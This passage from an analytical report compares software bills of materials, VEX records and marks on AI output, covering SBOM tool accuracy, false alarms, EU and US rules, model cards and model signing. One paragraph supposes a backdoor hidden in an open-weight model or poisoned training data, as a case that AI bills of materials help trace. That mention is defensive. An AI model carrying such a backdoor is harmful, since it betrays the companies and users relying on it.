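| GitHub | 57% | 38% | 87% |
| Microsoft | 66% | 98% | 80% |
| Trivy | 32% | 55% | 27% |
| Syft | 34% | 37% | 40% |

Under CISA's guidance, a buyer should ideally be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. Suppose 30 percent of a company's Java programs contain Log4j, and each tool misses Log4j as often as it misses other components. If the company used GitHub's tool, about 21 percent of the programs without Log4j on their lists would still contain it, compared with fewer than 1 percent if it used Microsoft's. The value of a missing entry as evidence therefore depends heavily on which tool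 made the list. CISA's new fields include the tool's name, which NTIA's original fields didn't.

*Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues in which the number of vulnerable components found in the same application ranged from 17 to 332 across nine tools. It also cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Of these images, 51 percent included software that someone had installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30 and 70 percent of those installations.

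Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, attribute much of the disagreement between tools to the tools' inputs. Many projects list only the components they use directly, with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file records the exact version of every component installed. When Zhou and colleagues gave Trivy and Syft lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, the two tools produced identical lists with no errors.

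That result is limited because Zhou and colleagues treated the lock files as the correct answer. They tested whether the tools could read those files, not whether the files matched the software that customers received. They also left out JavaScript, because both tools returned empty lists from its most common lock file. Many projects have no lock file, and the researchers could generate one automatically for 96 percent of the Rust projects that lacked one but only 19 percent of the Python ones.

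Standard formats haven't solved the problem either. Most organisations use one of two, SPDX or CycloneDX. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that a single tool could describe the same project inconsistently in the two formats. Some tools also reported different hashes from one another for the same file. *Mind the Gap* points out that the standards don't define precisely which components belong on the list. A company could therefore break the Cyber Resilience Act because of a poor tool and have no way of knowing.

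CISA wrote in explaining its July 2026 revision that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but the studies published that year don't support this as a general statement.

### From inventory to risk

Even an accurate SBOM shows only that a component is present. Zhou and colleagues took accurate lists for 16 projects and ran two popular vulnerability scanners on them. The scanners reported 113 flaws. The researchers checked the source code by hand and confirmed nine, so 92 percent of the warnings were false alarms. In most of those cases the project contained the flawed component but never used the part with the flaw. If each warning took half an hour to check, a developer would spend more than six hours for every real problem. This may help explain why people leave the lists unread. (The sample was small, and the researchers chose mostly projects with a typical number of warnings.)

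A companion record called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is meant to show whether a known flaw affects a particular product, which an SBOM does not. The supplier lists the product's status for that flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For example, the maker of AppointmentDesk might state that version 3.2 is not affected by the Log4j flaw because the company removed the vulnerable part before shipping. The hospital could then leave its booking system running. With only the SBOM, it would see log4j-core 2.14.1 listed and might shut the system down.

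VEX is usually a separate document because knowledge about flaws in a product's components can change while the components stay the same. In ENISA's survey, 76 percent of respondents considered it important or critical to receive statements from suppliers about whether flaws affect the suppliers' products.

Zhou and colleagues object that VEX is only a format for communicating a conclusion. Somebody still has to do the analysis, and VEX moves that work from the customer to the supplier. This seems sensible, because a supplier with 500 customers can examine its own code once instead of leaving each customer to try. But the supplier also has a reason to prefer "not affected", which spares it an urgent repair.

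Software can do some of the checking. Zhou and colleagues traced which functions a program calls and report that this could remove about 62 percent of the false alarms. The method is hard to automate because public descriptions of flaws often don't name the vulnerable function.

SBOMs and VEX separate origin from risk more cleanly than the records for AI output do. An SBOM lists what is in a product, and VEX shows whether a particular known vulnerability affects it. A mark on AI output does part of what an SBOM does, but there is no companion record to show whether the marked item contains an error.

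### SBOMs and AI marks compared

| | SBOMs | Marks on AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | EU from December 2027, optional in US federal purchasing | Already in force in the EU, China and California |
| Common format | Two main formats, with disagreement about contents | One main standard for signed metadata, but many separate watermark detectors |
| Creation at source | Automatic when developers build the software, if they set it up | Automatic when the generator makes the file, if its operator leaves marking on |
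| Accuracy | Tools often miss components or versions | Usually accurate about the generator's involvement, less so about the extent of it |
| Loss in transit | Suppliers often don't send the list, but a customer can ask again | Platforms often strip metadata, and a viewer can rarely get the original |
| Use by the recipient | Limited, mostly by security and development teams | Rare, unless a platform reads the mark and shows a label |
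| Liability | Fines, loss of access to the EU market and possible claims under a contract | Fines for companies, but viewers usually have no contract to rely on |

Marks compare well with SBOMs on accuracy, because a generator has to record only one fact about its own work, while an SBOM tool may have to reconstruct many facts about other people's work. This advantage lasts only while the content stays close to what the generator produced. SBOMs have a similar problem when a customer adds components after delivery.

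The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, close to the maximum for breaking the EU's rules on marking AI outputs. But the people affected have different remedies. If AppointmentDesk's maker leaves Log4j off its software bill of materials, the hospital may be able to withhold payment or claim damages. A reader deceived by an unmarked picture can complain to a regulator, but often can't find out which company's generator made it.

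The main weakness of the parallel is that SBOMs pass between companies that have a contract and expect to deal with each other again, while AI output passes between strangers, some of them hostile. Few suppliers want their customers to run a vulnerable copy of Log4j, so most errors in SBOMs come from poor tools or lack of effort, and better tools can correct them. But someone who posts a fake photograph of a politician will look for a way to remove the mark.

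Software has hostile suppliers too, and SBOMs protect against them much less well. Williams and Migues cite the security company Sonatype, which counted 512,847 malicious open-source packages discovered in a single year. An SBOM may correctly list such a package, but the entry doesn't help the buyer until someone discovers that the package is malicious. CISA warns that the author's signature on an SBOM doesn't show that the list is complete or correct. An attacker who controls the computer that builds the software could produce a false list with a valid signature, much as Nikon's camera signed a picture it had never taken.

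SBOM uptake is therefore better evidence about honest companies than about deceivers. Even among honest companies that could require SBOMs by contract, few always did. There is little reason to expect members of the public, who can't demand anything from the person who posted a picture, to check provenance more often.

### Model cards are a closer match

Model cards reach customers much like SBOMs do. A model card comes from a known developer, describes a product and remains available if a customer loses their copy. Business customers can also demand a better one before they sign a contract. Few purchasing departments read SBOMs, and if a hospital's purchasing department similarly never asks for a model's test results, the hospital will have missed its best opportunity to get them.

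A model card's claims, however, are closer to those of a VEX document. An SBOM entry is a fact that someone with access to the software can confirm by looking for the component. "Not affected" in a VEX document and "low risk" in a model card are both a supplier's judgments about its own product. The VEX judgment is much easier to check because it concerns one named flaw in one version, and an outside programmer can examine whether the program ever reaches the vulnerable code. A developer's finding that a model is low-risk covers many possible failures, including ones that nobody has thought to test.

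A buyer could ask for narrower statements, such as "In 2,000 dosage statements translated from English to Polish, this version made 14 errors." That would be closer to a VEX entry than a general safety rating would be, and another laboratory could repeat the test. It would also give the pharmacist the figure she needs.

### Bills of materials and signatures for models

An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM to the parts of an AI system, such as the base model and its version, the training datasets and the supporting software. The G7 countries and the EU published joint guidance on its minimum contents in May 2026. CISA's July document added no AI fields to the general list, but it mentioned model cards and the similar "data cards" for datasets as possible sources of further information.

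AI bills of materials would be most useful in a case like Log4j. Suppose a researcher discovers that someone planted harmful examples in a public dataset, or hid a backdoor in a popular open-weight model. Thousands of companies would want to know which of their products use that dataset or model, and they could find out from a good AI bill of materials. Someone buying a translation service could also use one to see that the service runs on last summer's model, and so know which model card to read.

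The lists would help less with everyday risk. An ordinary SBOM becomes useful when software compares it with a database of known flaws, and AI has no equally established database where users can look up how often a model gets a dose wrong. Developers also disclose so little about their training data that the dataset entries would often be blank. CISA asks SBOM authors to state whether a missing detail is unknown or deliberately withheld, which would be useful for AI too.

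Model signing applies the method behind Content Credentials to a model's files. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the files are the ones the signer released, so a criminal can't secretly substitute a version with a backdoor. The check doesn't help people who use the model through a website, because they never see its files.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. There seems to be no reliable count of how many models have signatures or AI bills of materials, but figures for ordinary software suggest the share may be small. In DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* (2026), fewer than one in five respondents always signed their SBOMs, and fewer than one in five always signed their container images. DigiCert sells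 certificates for signing, so it has an interest in showing that companies do too little signing.

Together these records could link an AI output to information about risk:

1. The output's Content Credential names the exact model and gives the hash of its files.
2. The developer's signature confirms which release has that hash.
3. The AI bill of materials lists what the release was built from.
4. The model card reports how that release performed in tests.

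Each step relies on a detail that is often optional or missing, and a screenshot can break the chain at the start.

### What a mandate changes first

The evidence from SBOMs suggests only that a mandate increases the production of documents faster than their use. In an ENISA survey about two years before the Cyber Resilience Act was due to apply in full, 43 percent of respondents said the law had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools, and another 29 percent reported a moderate influence. Yet only 7 percent had closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them.

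Use may take longer to spread than production, since companies have to produce good lists before anyone can rely on them. Williams and Migues' interviews are also several years old, and automated handling of vulnerabilities has probably become more common since. But the law favours production over use. An inspector can check that a file exists more easily than whether anyone has read it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to use SBOMs when they handle vulnerabilities in their own products, but places no similar requirement on their customers.

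The EU's marking rules have the same imbalance, since they don't require platforms to read the marks that AI companies add. Judging by the uptake of SBOMs, the number of marked files and available detectors should rise well before many more people learn anything from them.

Use of marks could still spread faster than use of SBOMs, because a single large platform can read marks for hundreds of millions of viewers, while every company that buys software needs its own staff and tools to read SBOMs. California's rules for large platforms will test this from January 2027, and regulators could measure the effect by repeating Indicator's audits.
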